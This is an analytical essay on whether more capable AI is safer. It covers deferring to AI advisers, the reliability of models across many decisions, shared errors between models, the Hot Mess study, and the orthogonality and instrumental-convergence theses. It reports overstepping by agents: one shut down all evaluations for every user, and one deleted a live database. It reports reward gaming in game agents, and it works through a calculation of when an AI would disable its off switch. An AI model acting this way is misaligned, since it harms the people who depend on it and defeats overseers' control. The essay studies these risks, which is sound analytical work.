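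The post's author had hoped to make AIs better at philosophy, but came to think this might be too hard. Feedback is also sparse in strategy, but people have a clearer idea of what good strategy is, and developers can build up to it from smaller problems that are easier to train on. The author also prefers persuasion to an older idea, that AIs should refuse to do research that makes AI more capable, because a company would regard refusal as a fault and train it away.

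The post acknowledges the danger that a misaligned AI could use the same skill to take over. Whether teaching AIs strategy lowers the overall risk therefore depends on how likely they are to be aligned. Suppose, purely for illustration, that better strategy would cut the risk of a disastrous transition by 10 percentage points if they are aligned, and raise the risk of a takeover by 30 points if they are not. Teaching them strategy would then lower the overall risk only if the chance that they are aligned is above 75%, since 0.75 × 10 equals 0.25 × 30. If the benefit and the harm were the same size, the threshold would be 50%.

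Several commenters on the post doubt that the problem is a lack of insight. One points out that plenty of people already see that building superintelligence right now is a bad idea, but they cannot coordinate everyone else. AIs will at some point have far more influence than those people do, but the same commenter expects that most AIs that manage to refuse to improve themselves will already have taken over. Another suggests that AI advisers could help rivals agree on a pause if each side had good reason to trust the other's adviser, and thinks this would take auditing and new institutions that greater capability will not bring by itself.

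A third commenter guesses that an AI could improve itself a great deal while staying reasonably safe. If so, an AI that cared only about its own future would have little reason to want a pause. Even an AI that cared about people might not give honest advice, because a company that disliked its warnings could train it to underrate the risk.

### What full deference would require

In a post on full deference, Redwood Research considers going further than taking advice from AIs. Full deference here means that AIs do nearly all the work of building more capable and better-aligned successors, handle outside dangers such as rival projects and bioweapons, and make the strategic decisions. People could not check this work properly. They can test a program by running it, but to review several years of conceptual research they would have to learn much of what the researchers learned, which may itself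 take years.

The AIs would have to meet demanding conditions. They must not be scheming, which means pretending to be aligned while pursuing their own ends. They must be corrigible, meaning a designated group of people can still correct them or shut them down. On messy questions with little or no feedback, their judgement must be about as good as the best human experts'. These conditions must hold for as long as the AIs are working. In the post's scenario, up to hundreds of thousands of copies each work for months at perhaps fifty times human speed, so each does the equivalent of a decade or two of human work.

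The post estimates that if developers carry on as they are, somewhat more of the risk will come from AIs that are not aligned, wise or competent enough for the job than from AIs that scheme, even though scheming gets most of the attention in discussions of this kind. Scheming accounts for most of the remaining risk only when a developer tries hard to be safe and has months to spare.

The first AIs in charge would not need to be perfect, because they could spend part of their time improving the alignment and wisdom of the next generation, which would do the same for the one after it. The post calls the set of starting points from which this works the "Basin of Good Deference". It expresses fair confidence that something like the basin exists, but uncertainty about how hard it is to reach. Its tentative estimate is that AIs that start well and have a lead of perhaps a month over other dangers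 would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks.

The judgement of later AIs can depend heavily on that of the first generation, as a toy model illustrates. In the model, each generation's judgement is scored out of 100. A generation above 60 removes more flaws from its successor than it introduces, and one below 60 does the reverse, so the distance from 60 is assumed to grow by a fifth each time. AIs that start at 65 reach 91 after ten generations, and AIs that start at 55 fall to 29. After one generation, the scores have moved by only one point, to 66 and 54, so people would need a very good test of strategic judgement to tell whether it was improving or getting worse.

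### How capable the AIs should be

Redwood Research recommends that people defer to AIs only slightly above the minimum capability for the job, rather than wait for the most capable AI they can get. It expects AIs well beyond the best human experts to be more likely to scheme and harder to catch. Such AIs would also be harder to oversee in training, and therefore harder to align. A weaker AI is easier to contain if it is misaligned, and less dangerous if someone steals it. It can also work very quickly on whether to hand over to a stronger one.

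This argument assumes that judgement improves sharply up to some level and only slowly after that. The table gives invented risks, in percentage points, for AIs at five levels of capability. The two cases have the same risk from scheming and differ only in the risk from poor judgement.

| Capability level | Risk from scheming | Risk from poor judgement, sharp fall | Total, sharp fall | Risk from poor judgement, gradual fall | Total, gradual fall |
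|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 60 | 62 | 60 | 62 |
| 2 | 4 | 10 | 14 | 40 | 44 |
| 3 | 8 | 9 | 17 | 25 | 33 |
| 4 | 14 | 8 | 22 | 15 | 29 |
| 5 | 22 | 8 | 30 | 10 | 32 |

With a sharp fall, the safest choice is level 2, just above the point where judgement becomes good enough. With a gradual fall, it is level 4, and even there the risk is twice as high as in the first case. In general, the best level is where a further step up would add as much risk from scheming as it would remove from poor judgement. According to the post, this is hard to estimate now and will probably still be hard when someone has to decide. No one has measured how scheming grows with capability at the levels that matter, though it makes sense that a system needs some skill to deceive its developers for long.

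Speed might be a reason to prefer a more capable AI, which might work 500 times as fast as people when a weaker one managed only 20 times. The post argues that the extra speed saves little time, because people will need at least a few months to prepare a safe handover anyway. That is true if the work left to the AIs is fairly small. With three months of preparation and work that would take people two years, the total is about 4.2 months at 20 times human speed and just over 3 months at 500 times. If the work would take people twenty years, the totals are 15 months and 3.5 months, and a great deal could go wrong in the extra year. The weaker AIs would then have to gain time, perhaps by negotiating with rivals, or upgrade themselves sooner than the post recommends.

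The post itself raises a more basic doubt, that there may be no AI that is only just good enough. Strategic questions come with very little data, so an AI may need to learn from a few examples as efficiently as the best human experts do. Such an AI could also train on far more experience than anyone gets in a lifetime, so it might soon be superhuman at almost everything. The post's guess is that AIs can do without such efficiency, partly because they can compensate with more data. But rare decisions provide little data, so this reply is weakest for the decisions with the highest stakes.

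Human-level judgement may not be enough either, because experts on AI risk disagree sharply about what to do. The post argues that deferring to AIs that reasoned as well as any of several named experts, who themselves disagree a great deal, would probably carry moderately low risk, and that worse judgement within that range would mostly waste time. This seems right for research, where a wrong idea can take up a year and then be dropped, but less so for a decision to launch a successor AI that nobody can switch off.

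Before handing over to AIs, people would want evidence that the AIs' judgement was good enough. The post suggests that developers could train an AI only on material from before a certain date and see whether it works out what researchers later established, or set it problems from unpublished research. They could deliberately supervise some models less well in training and measure how much worse those models behave, to estimate how models behave on work that people cannot supervise at all. They could also run a trial handover a fifth as long as the real one. But according to the post, strategic decisions will probably be harder to test against past cases than research is. If that turned out to be the main obstacle, the post suggests that people keep making those decisions for a while and leave the rest of the work to AIs. This would be slower, and competition might not allow the time.

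A company might also ignore good advice. One concern in the post is that companies will put off handing decisions to AIs, because this sounds more frightening than training a more powerful model, and will keep raising capability in the meantime. The post also describes hypothetical leaders who would rather have a 90% chance of building superintelligence themselves, with a 30% chance of an AI takeover, than a 20% chance of building it with no takeover risk. An AI adviser could estimate all of those probabilities correctly and still not change their minds.

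## Reliability across many consequential decisions

Suppose leaders did follow an AI's advice, and its judgement was excellent. It would still make a mistake now and then, and the number of catastrophes would depend on how many decisions it made as well as on how good each one was. If each decision has a chance *p* of ending in disaster, and there are *N* decisions, the chance of at least one disaster is:

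1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If each decision independently has probability *p* of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in *N* decisions is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. For example, if the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000 per decision, the chance of at least one disaster in 10,000 decisions is 63%.

Now suppose a better model makes disaster ten times less likely per decision. If it only takes over the old model's work, the overall risk falls below 10%, as believers in the claim expect. But if people trust it enough to give it a hundred times as many decisions, disaster is nearly certain.

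| Chance of disaster per decision | Number of decisions | Average number of disasters | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 in 100 million | 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 1% |

Industries that run dangerous machines for long periods plan for risk that accumulates with use. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) reports that the US aviation regulator aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

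Only decisions that could end in catastrophe count towards *N*, so an officer who uses GenAI.mil to edit a memo doesn't increase it. Some of these decisions, such as how to respond to a missile warning, don't come up more often just because the AI adviser is good. Others can multiply quickly once a model seems trustworthy, for example when a company lets AI agents change the software that runs a power grid.

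The formula also assumes that the decisions are independent, so that a mistake in one doesn't make a mistake in another more likely. Copies of the same model break this assumption. Suppose 1,000 command posts use copies of one model to read the same ambiguous radar picture, and each copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of misreading it. If the copies err independently, there is a 9.5% chance that at least one post gets it wrong, but nearly always only one will, and the others will have read the picture correctly. If the copies always err together, the chance of any mistake is only 1 in 10,000, but then all 1,000 posts are wrong at once. The average number of misreadings is 0.1 in both cases. Shared errors therefore make failures rarer but larger. That is safer if one misreading is enough to start a war, but much more dangerous if the other posts would have corrected it.

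### How consistent the best models are

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how consistently models get easy questions right. They wrote 544 questions, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four, each made up of an original and three variants with different names, order or details. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The researchers used these answers to calculate the chance that a model would get all four versions right four times each, or 16 correct answers out of 16.

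The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but right on all 16 tries only 86% of the time on average. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on a single try and 92.4% on all 16. If its errors had been random, it would have got all 16 right only about 70% of the time (0.978 to the power of 16). It did better because its errors were concentrated on a few questions that it got wrong almost every time. Asking it again therefore barely helped. With four tries at each question, it found the right answer at least once 97.9% of the time, a gain of 0.1 points. Other models were more erratic. Averaged over all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model failed in all six runs, and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

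These failure rates do not apply to ordinary work, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. Visual mistakes made up 73% of the wrong answers, so the results are more relevant to tasks like reading radar than to weighing a treaty. Individual volunteers got 90.8% of the original questions right, even though Kelly and colleagues had dropped every question that fewer than three of the four volunteers solved. On a single try, the best models were more accurate than an individual volunteer.

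Newer versions were also more consistent. The share of groups with 16 out of 16 rose from 83.4% for GPT-6 Astra to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and from 49.7% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 73.7% for Fable 5.2. That supports the claim, but general capability predicts reliability only loosely. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch AI's index, but this time Astra is almost 19 points ahead.

Even a perfect score would be weak evidence that a model avoids catastrophic choices. If a model makes no errors in *n* independent tries, we can only rule out error rates above about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Each model made 3,264 attempts at the exam, so a model that never failed could still have an error rate of 1 in 1,100. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 error-free tries that resemble the real decisions.

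The record is less encouraging for agents, which take many steps to finish a task. Rabanser and colleagues gave 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, the same tasks five times each. The models had to find information with a web browser and other tools in one set of tasks, and serve an airline's customers in the other. The overall reliability score combined how consistent the agents were, how well they coped with reworded instructions and faulty tools, and how well their stated confidence matched their results. It rose only slightly in two years, while accuracy rose a great deal. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

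Part of that last result comes from how Rabanser and colleagues define consistency. If a model succeeds at a task with frequency *s*, its score is (2*s* − 1)². A model that always fails therefore gets a perfect 1, while one that succeeds seven times in ten gets 0.16, even though the second is more useful. The models' compliance with rules is better evidence for the claim. Recent models broke rules, such as the one against changing a booking without authorisation, much less often than older ones.

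### Errors that models share

Ten copies of one model are hardly more informative than one, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a leader would naturally assume. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of a model traded on the answers to 50 questions. The paper reports that the group was right 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% for a single copy working alone. In separate runs, the errors of copies of the same model had a correlation of 0.68 (0 means unrelated and 1 means identical).

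If *N* advisers' errors have a correlation of ρ, together they are worth only this many independent ones:

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

For ten advisers and a correlation of 0.68, this comes to 1.4. A million copies would still be worth less than 1.5.

A government might instead consult models from several companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions whose answers were already known, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. The likely reasons include overlapping training data and similar training methods.

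Some of this correlation would exist even if the models shared no flaws. Two excellent forecasters who both give an event a 10% chance will both be off by 0.9 if it happens. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the general point that models can look too similar merely because some questions are hard for everyone. Whatever the cause, a second opinion is less useful to a leader when the second adviser tends to be wrong whenever the first one is.

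Greater capability may make the problem worse, because earlier research suggests that different models' errors become more alike as the models improve. Even in Humanity's First Exam, where every question is easy for people, different models tended to fail the same questions. In one group of four questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while almost all of them answered the other three correctly.

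Buyers have little reason to avoid relying on the same model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker and still leave everyone worse off than if they had relied on noisier but independent judges. It is sensible for an army to buy the most accurate model, but if every army buys it, they could all misread the same crisis.

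### The Hot Mess study

Whether a second try helps depends on what kind of mistake the model makes. One bathroom scale always reads 2 kilograms too heavy. Another reads 2 kilograms too heavy half the time and 2 kilograms too light the other half. Both have an average squared error of 4, but weighing yourself again helps only with the erratic scale. Statisticians call the steady kind of error bias and the erratic kind variance:

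Error = Bias² + Variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this formula to ask what the failures of more capable AI will look like. A model with high bias makes the same mistake every time, as it would if it steadily pursued a wrong goal. A model with high variance fails differently each time, and the title calls this a hot mess. The study's main measure is error-incoherence, the share of a model's total error that comes from inconsistency between runs:

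Error-incoherence = Variance / Error

Error-incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old model has a squared bias of 6 and a variance of 4, and its successor has 0.5 and 1.5. Total error falls from 10 to 2, but error-incoherence rises from 40% to 75%.

In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested reasoning models of the time: Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixed bugs in real software, and responded to questions such as whether they would resist being modified. Each model usually attempted each question at least 30 times, so the researchers could separate its average answer from the variation around it.

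The clearest finding is that, on all of these tasks, errors were more incoherent when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. To check whether this was only because hard questions take longer, Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were more incoherent.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the pattern in this comparison may come from the questions and not from the models, because a long chain of reasoning can make more of the answers to a question seem plausible than a short one can. The critique is right that the experiment cannot show which explanation is correct. Under either explanation, unusually long reasoning would be a warning sign for an official deciding whether to trust a model's answer.

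The results on model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. As the models grew, their remaining errors became less incoherent on easy general-knowledge questions and slightly more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger models improved more quickly at identifying the right target than at reaching it consistently, so variance made up more of their error.

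Humanity's First Exam fits the result for easy questions. Almost all of the exam was easy for GPT-6.2 Astra, and nearly all of its few errors were consistent across attempts. If this pattern holds more widely, copies of a very capable model will share the same mistakes on routine work and asking again will not catch them, while mistakes on the hardest problems will be more erratic.

Erratic mistakes are easier to reduce. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same science question, a method called ensembling, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers and bias stayed the same. For the successor in the invented example, averaging ten answers would cut the variance from 1.5 to 0.15 and the total error from 2 to 0.65. No amount of averaging could take it below 0.5, the part that comes from bias. Allowing models to reason for longer also reduced error-incoherence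 a little, except in Sonnet 4. (This does not contradict the finding on length, which concerns attempts that ran long without any change in the limit.)

Hägele and colleagues point out that ensembling, which combines several answers to the same question, is often impractical for agents because an agent cannot return to the moment before it acted. Ensembling is easier when the model only gives advice. A president's staff can ask it the same question fifty times and compare the answers before anyone acts.

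### Criticism of the study

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM argues that the study defines incoherence in a narrow technical sense but draws conclusions that depend on the everyday one. A model with almost no bias and slightly more variance would count as extremely incoherent even if it were hardly ever wrong, so a high incoherence score should not reassure anyone. RobertM also thinks that most of the experiments show incoherence staying level or falling as models grow, and that none of them justifies predictions about superintelligence.

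The researchers agreed in the comments on the post that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, and they rewrote their blog summary to say throughout that it concerns the make-up of errors, not their number. They stood by the finding on length, and one of them argued that measured trends in small models predict the behaviour of later systems better than thought experiments do. Another post, *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, accepts the finding but objects that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure, each with its own cause and remedy.

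RobertM is right that a trend in multiple-choice answers by models from 2025 is thin evidence about superintelligence. The more modest conclusion in the revised summary is that making models larger improves accuracy but does not reliably make the remaining errors more consistent. This partly supports the claim that capability makes AI safer, since total error fell, but it does not show how much harm the remaining errors would do.

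### Harder tasks

One reason to expect continued mistakes is that people give more capable systems harder work. If a company hands over each task as soon as a model can complete it 99% of the time, the error rate on the newest tasks will stay at 1% however good the model becomes.

In its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the model the best-aligned it had released, by a significant margin, but also the one that probably posed the greatest risk from misalignment. To explain how both could be true, Anthropic compared the model to an experienced mountaineering guide. An experienced guide is more careful than a novice but is hired for harder climbs and takes clients to more dangerous places, which can more than cancel out the extra care.

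Anthropic gives three reasons the comparison fits. A more capable model can do more damage when it does act badly. Its methods are less intuitive, so a user who glances at its work is less likely to notice a problem. And because it usually works well, people give it more freedom and watch it less.

Anthropic's staff saw a few dozen significant incidents while using the model internally, nearly all of them with earlier versions. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation that was no longer producing useful results, and it shut down all similar evaluations for every user, despite specific warnings to be careful. Anthropic says these versions were still less prone to unwanted actions than the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. The company had not realised how much risk they posed when it began using them.

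The argument describes what companies do well, but it doesn't fully show that catastrophes will continue. Failing at a hard task is often harmless, as when a model gets a proof wrong, so the argument holds only where the stakes rise along with the difficulty. They do for a guide and for an agent with access to a company's servers, but a missile warning doesn't become harder to interpret when the adviser improves. A better model should make fewer mistakes on decisions like this, whose difficulty doesn't depend on the model's ability.

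People also choose how reliable a system must be before they hand over a task. They could accept 99% reliability for drafting reports and require far more for anything irreversible. Rabanser and colleagues similarly recommend that the required reliability rise with an agent's autonomy. They note that an agent that succeeds nine times in ten may be a useful assistant but still be unacceptable when acting on its own. Competition makes these requirements harder to keep, and so does a long run of success, after which they begin to look like a waste of money.

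### Checks, second opinions and reversible steps

Checks can greatly reduce the chance of disaster. If a million decisions would lead to ten disasters on average, one check that misses a tenth of the dangerous errors reduces the average to one, which still leaves a 63% chance of at least one disaster. Three such checks, if independent, reduce the average to 0.01 and the chance to about 1%.

But the checkers may share a blind spot. Suppose each still misses a tenth of the errors, but half of those misses are errors that all three overlook. The chance of at least one disaster is then about 39%. Adding more checkers with the same blind spot would hardly lower it, and two checkers that fail in different ways would catch more errors than a dozen that share a blind spot.

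People are a good choice for the second checker because they find different questions hard. In Kelly and colleagues' data, the kinds of question people got wrong most often tended to be the ones models got right, with a rank correlation of −0.64. People were worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and the models were weak at counting objects in pictures, which people found easy. This difference is a reason to keep a human involved in the decision even when the human is less accurate overall, provided the human forms a view before seeing the model's.

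Limited human attention makes rare errors hard to catch. If 1 in 100,000 decisions contains a dangerous error, a person who reviews one decision a minute will see one about every ten months of full-time work. Few people could stay alert for that long, and a capable model's errors are also harder to recognise. Reviewers can do better if they examine only the decisions with the highest stakes, or those on which models disagree, although selecting by disagreement will miss any error that the models share.

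Making actions reversible limits the damage from errors that nobody spots beforehand. Rabanser and colleagues describe how an AI coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. With a recent backup, an accident like that can be fixed in an afternoon. For the same reason, Anthropic urged outside users of Mythos Preview not to deploy it where reckless actions could cause harm that is hard to reverse. The advice still applies, since Anthropic reported that a later model, Mythos 5, did slightly worse than Mythos Preview in tests of its behaviour and still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions.

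Decision-makers facing an irreversible choice can often take a smaller step that can be undone. The government that feared for its airfields could scatter its aircraft to civilian airports and call them back the next morning if no attack came. A more capable planner should be better at finding such steps, which protect against its own mistakes as well as everyone else's. But these steps take time, and they work only if the people in charge are willing to accept the burden of a precaution that usually turns out to be unnecessary.

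## Whether intelligence brings good goals

Checks and reversible steps protect people from a decision-maker's mistakes, but a system with bad goals can cause a catastrophe without making a mistake. Better judgement and greater reliability make such a system more dangerous. More capable AI is therefore safer only if its goals are already good or improve as it becomes more intelligent.

In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett warn against relying on what they describe as an unspoken assumption that more intelligent AI will also be more moral. The idea has some common sense behind it because, as Dung explains in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, a more intelligent person should reason better and know more, including about morality. Dung cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported Nazi Germany, with Werner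 Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception.

That history is weaker evidence than it looks. Many of the great scientists of the time were Jewish or had Jewish relatives, so they needed no special moral insight to oppose the Nazis. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, who had both won the Nobel Prize in Physics, campaigned for the Nazis. Even if intelligence and decency were firmly linked in people, the link might not extend to machines, which have neither a human brain nor a human childhood.

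### The orthogonality thesis

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. A person can use beliefs to predict what an action will lead to, but also has to want something. Hume concluded that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. On this view, a ruler who would destroy a continent to avoid a small embarrassment has terrible desires but may be reasoning perfectly well.

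Bostrom (2012) makes a related claim about machines in *The Superintelligent Will*. His orthogonality thesis is that an agent could in principle have more or less any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is only a means to something else. The word "orthogonal" compares intelligence and goals to the perpendicular axes of a graph, with a possible agent at almost every point. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which is close to capability as defined earlier.

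The formula for expected value shows why the thesis is plausible. A more capable system estimates the probabilities P better and thinks of more actions to compare, but neither determines the values V. If a programmer reversed the sign of every V, the same system would look for the worst outcome as skilfully as it had looked for the best.

The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that strongly wanted to be less intelligent might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom also points out that the thesis can be true even if Hume was wrong and a belief about right and wrong can motivate an agent by itself. The agent might have a stronger desire that overrides the belief, or might be highly intelligent without ever forming it.

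In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, both as theoretical designs that nobody could build and as physically possible machines.

Neither version of the thesis shows that bad goals are likely. A locksmith could cut a key of almost any shape, but most of his keys will open somebody's door because that is what customers ask for. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for arguing that bad goals are possible and then proceeding as if they had shown that bad goals were probable, which makes hostile AI seem likelier than the argument warrants. The thesis refutes the claim that a sufficiently intelligent AI must be good, but the likelihood of a good one depends on how developers build and train it.

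In 2012, Bostrom guessed that it would be easier to build a superintelligence that cared only about calculating the digits of pi than one that cared about human welfare. Developers had not yet begun training their most capable systems on enormous amounts of human writing.

### Why different goals lead to the same means

Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that some means are useful for almost any final goal. They include staying in operation, keeping one's current goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. An AI that only wanted to count the grains of sand on a beach could not finish if someone switched it off, and it could count faster with more computers. A more intelligent agent is more likely to notice that such means would help it.

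More capability can therefore change an agent's behaviour while its goals stay the same. Suppose an AI values continuing to run at 100 points and being switched off at zero. There is a 20% chance that its operators will switch it off, so leaving the off switch alone is worth 80 points on average. Successfully disabling the switch is worth 95 points, after subtracting 5 for the effort. If the operators catch the AI trying, they shut it down and it gets zero.

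Disabling the switch raises the AI's expected score only if the chance of success is above 84% (80 divided by 95). A weak AI with an even chance of success therefore leaves the switch alone and looks obedient, while a stronger AI with the same goal and a 95% chance disables it. The calculation is the same whatever the points stand for, so it applies to an AI that counts sand and to one that manages a country's electricity.

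Bostrom warns of the same kind of sudden change. An AI with a strange goal might promote human welfare while doing so best served that goal, then turn on people as soon as it did not. The earlier argument that a far-sighted agent avoids ruin is therefore only partly reassuring, because such an agent would avoid its own ruin, and people could ruin it by switching it off.

The thesis has limits. An agent that cares only about finishing today's task has little reason to keep itself running tomorrow. Bostrom adds that an agent may not find expansion worthwhile if it lacks the technology to expand using few resources or faces competitors of similar strength. But even an agent with a modest goal may seek more resources than the goal seems to require. An AI that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to recheck its count, as long as doing so didn't sacrifice anything it cared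 about.

### Moral truth and motivation

Immanuel Kant took the opposite view to Hume's. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) summarises Kant as holding that greater rationality or intelligence brings better insight into what is moral and more motivation to do it. If that is right and applies to machines, a superintelligence should be much more moral than people as well as much more intelligent, which would strongly support the claim that capability makes AI safer.

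However, Kant's kind of rationality may already include morality, in which case an agent could be good at planning without being rational in Kant's sense. Bostrom illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight headache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but the man could still plan very well, for example by scheduling all his operations for Tuesdays.

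Another argument comes from moral realists, who believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Some of them find it hard to believe that a mind vastly more intelligent than any human would fail to see that happiness is worth pursuing and paperclips are not. According to Dung, this argument requires that there are objective moral truths, that a superintelligence can know them, and that internalism is true, meaning that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it.

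Both premises have support among philosophers. In a 2020 survey, 65% of specialists in this area accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. The share who hold both views could be as low as 7%, and Dung thinks that realists are especially likely to reject internalism. Many internalists also accept only a weaker version, in which moral judgement motivates people who are psychologically normal, or motivates only when nothing outweighs it. An AI might not be psychologically normal, and its other goals might outweigh its moral ones.

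Dung argues that even the strong version of internalism would not protect anyone, because it concerns what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a professor of ethics wrote excellent papers and gave good advice but never felt any pull to follow it, a strong internalist would say that the professor was only using moral words, not making moral judgements. Likewise, if an AI said that killing was wrong and then killed everyone, the internalist would conclude that it had never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but this would not have prevented the deaths.

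Such an AI could miss an important moral truth and still plan better than everyone else, and its planning is what makes it dangerous. It could therefore be dangerous even if moral realists are right that a superintelligence should not miss such a truth.

In a more practical argument that Dung also discusses, the philosopher Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to evidence may depend on each other. He cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as support. If so, AI systems would normally acquire moral abilities along with general intelligence, and removing the moral abilities would damage the intelligence. This is compatible with the orthogonality thesis because it concerns what usually happens, not what is possible. Unlike moral realism, it is a claim about how learning works, so experiments could test it.

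Dung replies that abilities are not goals. A good con artist must understand well what the victim hopes for and fears, and may know that the fraud is wrong. Railton's evidence might show that moral ability comes with intelligence, but people also need the AI to care about what it knows.

### Two senses of intelligence

The orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Müller and Cannon accept it for instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve a given goal, but argue that people misuse it in the usual argument for existential risk from AI. As they reconstruct it, that argument also assumes that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. In their view, this other premise is about general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. If "intelligence" changes its meaning between the premises, the conclusion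 does not follow.

Müller and Cannon's main example is a greatly improved version of the Go-playing program AlphaGo. People who warn about AI expect such a system to realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon argue that a system able to work this out should also be able to consider that promises are worth keeping, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. They compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier who finds good ways to carry out an order, and general intelligence to a general who keeps redefining the problem and may give up a battle to win the war.

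The comparison does not quite support their argument, because the general who gives up the battle still wants to win the war. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argues more broadly that all intelligence seems to serve some goal, so both premises can use the instrumental sense of the word. A superintelligent Go player could consider whether killing everyone is bad. But if "bad" meant "leads to fewer wins at Go", it would reject the idea as it would any other false claim. Häggström concedes that moral realism leaves this partly unsettled, since "bad" might have a meaning that does not depend on the agent's goals.

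Häggström also explains why an agent might reflect on its final goal and keep it. Suppose an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible asks itself whether it should protect ecosystems instead. It can only compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would produce, and protecting ecosystems would produce fewer, so it keeps its goal. Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first AI adopts the new goal, and promises it a mountain of paperclips if it agrees. The first AI then changes its goal because that produces more paperclips.

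People sometimes revise their deepest goals, as Müller and Cannon stress. Dung suggests that people's real final goals may be basic drives, such as breathing and eating, which they do not revise. Hunger strikers seem to be counterexamples. Dung also suggests, more convincingly, that training may fix an AI's goals independently of its reasoning, which need not be true of people. Häggström thinks people change their goals so readily partly because they do not know what those goals are.

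The paperclip argument assumes an agent with one precise goal, but a language model trained on human writing might have many vague tendencies that conflict. Reflection could then change what it pursues, as it does with people, though the change might not be for the better.

Müller and Cannon still accept that a highly capable instrumental AI could cause very significant damage, perhaps even a catastrophe, if people designed or used it badly. An AI adviser in a nuclear crisis could wrongly recommend a launch without being superintelligent or entirely outside human control.

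### What models learn from human writing

Language models are much less likely to take instructions too literally than the machines in many older stories about dangerous AI. King Midas's wish was granted too literally when he asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then could not eat. Someone who asks a capable model how to end a war quickly does not need to add that killing everyone on one side is unacceptable. Models learn from text in which people explain what they want, complain about what they got and argue about what is fair, and a model has to capture much of this to predict what people will write next.

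This supports the claim that more capable AI is safer, at least for catastrophes that result from misunderstanding. It also means developers no longer have to define decency from scratch. A model already has a fairly good idea of what a decent person would do, so training only has to make it act that way.

But a model can use its understanding of what people value to pursue almost any goal. It learns how to comfort a frightened person and how to blackmail one from the same writing. A model that understands instructions perfectly may also carry them out for a general who is planning a conquest. The general would consider that model very well aligned, even though it was helping him harm the people of another country.

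How a model uses its understanding depends heavily on later training, much of which is reinforcement learning. According to Dung, present methods come close to demonstrating orthogonality in practice, because developers can train a system to excel at almost any reward. Some systems trained to score points in video games have learned to collect them by moving in circles instead of playing properly. Dung leaves open whether such a wide range of rewards could also produce a system with broad abilities in the real world. If only some rewards could, broad ability would put some limits on a system's goals.

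Unlike the game-playing systems, which had no information about what their designers wanted, a modern language model would understand that driving in circles is not the point of a race. But if circling earned the most points in training, the training would still push the model to circle. Better understanding could even help it predict what its graders would reward, including where those rewards differed from what the graders really wanted.

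### Optimising a flawed measure

Developers reward an AI for what a person rates highly, or for what another program, called a reward model, predicts people will rate highly, because they cannot reward good conduct directly. Both measures contain errors, and according to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when people target it. A simple model shows when this is true.

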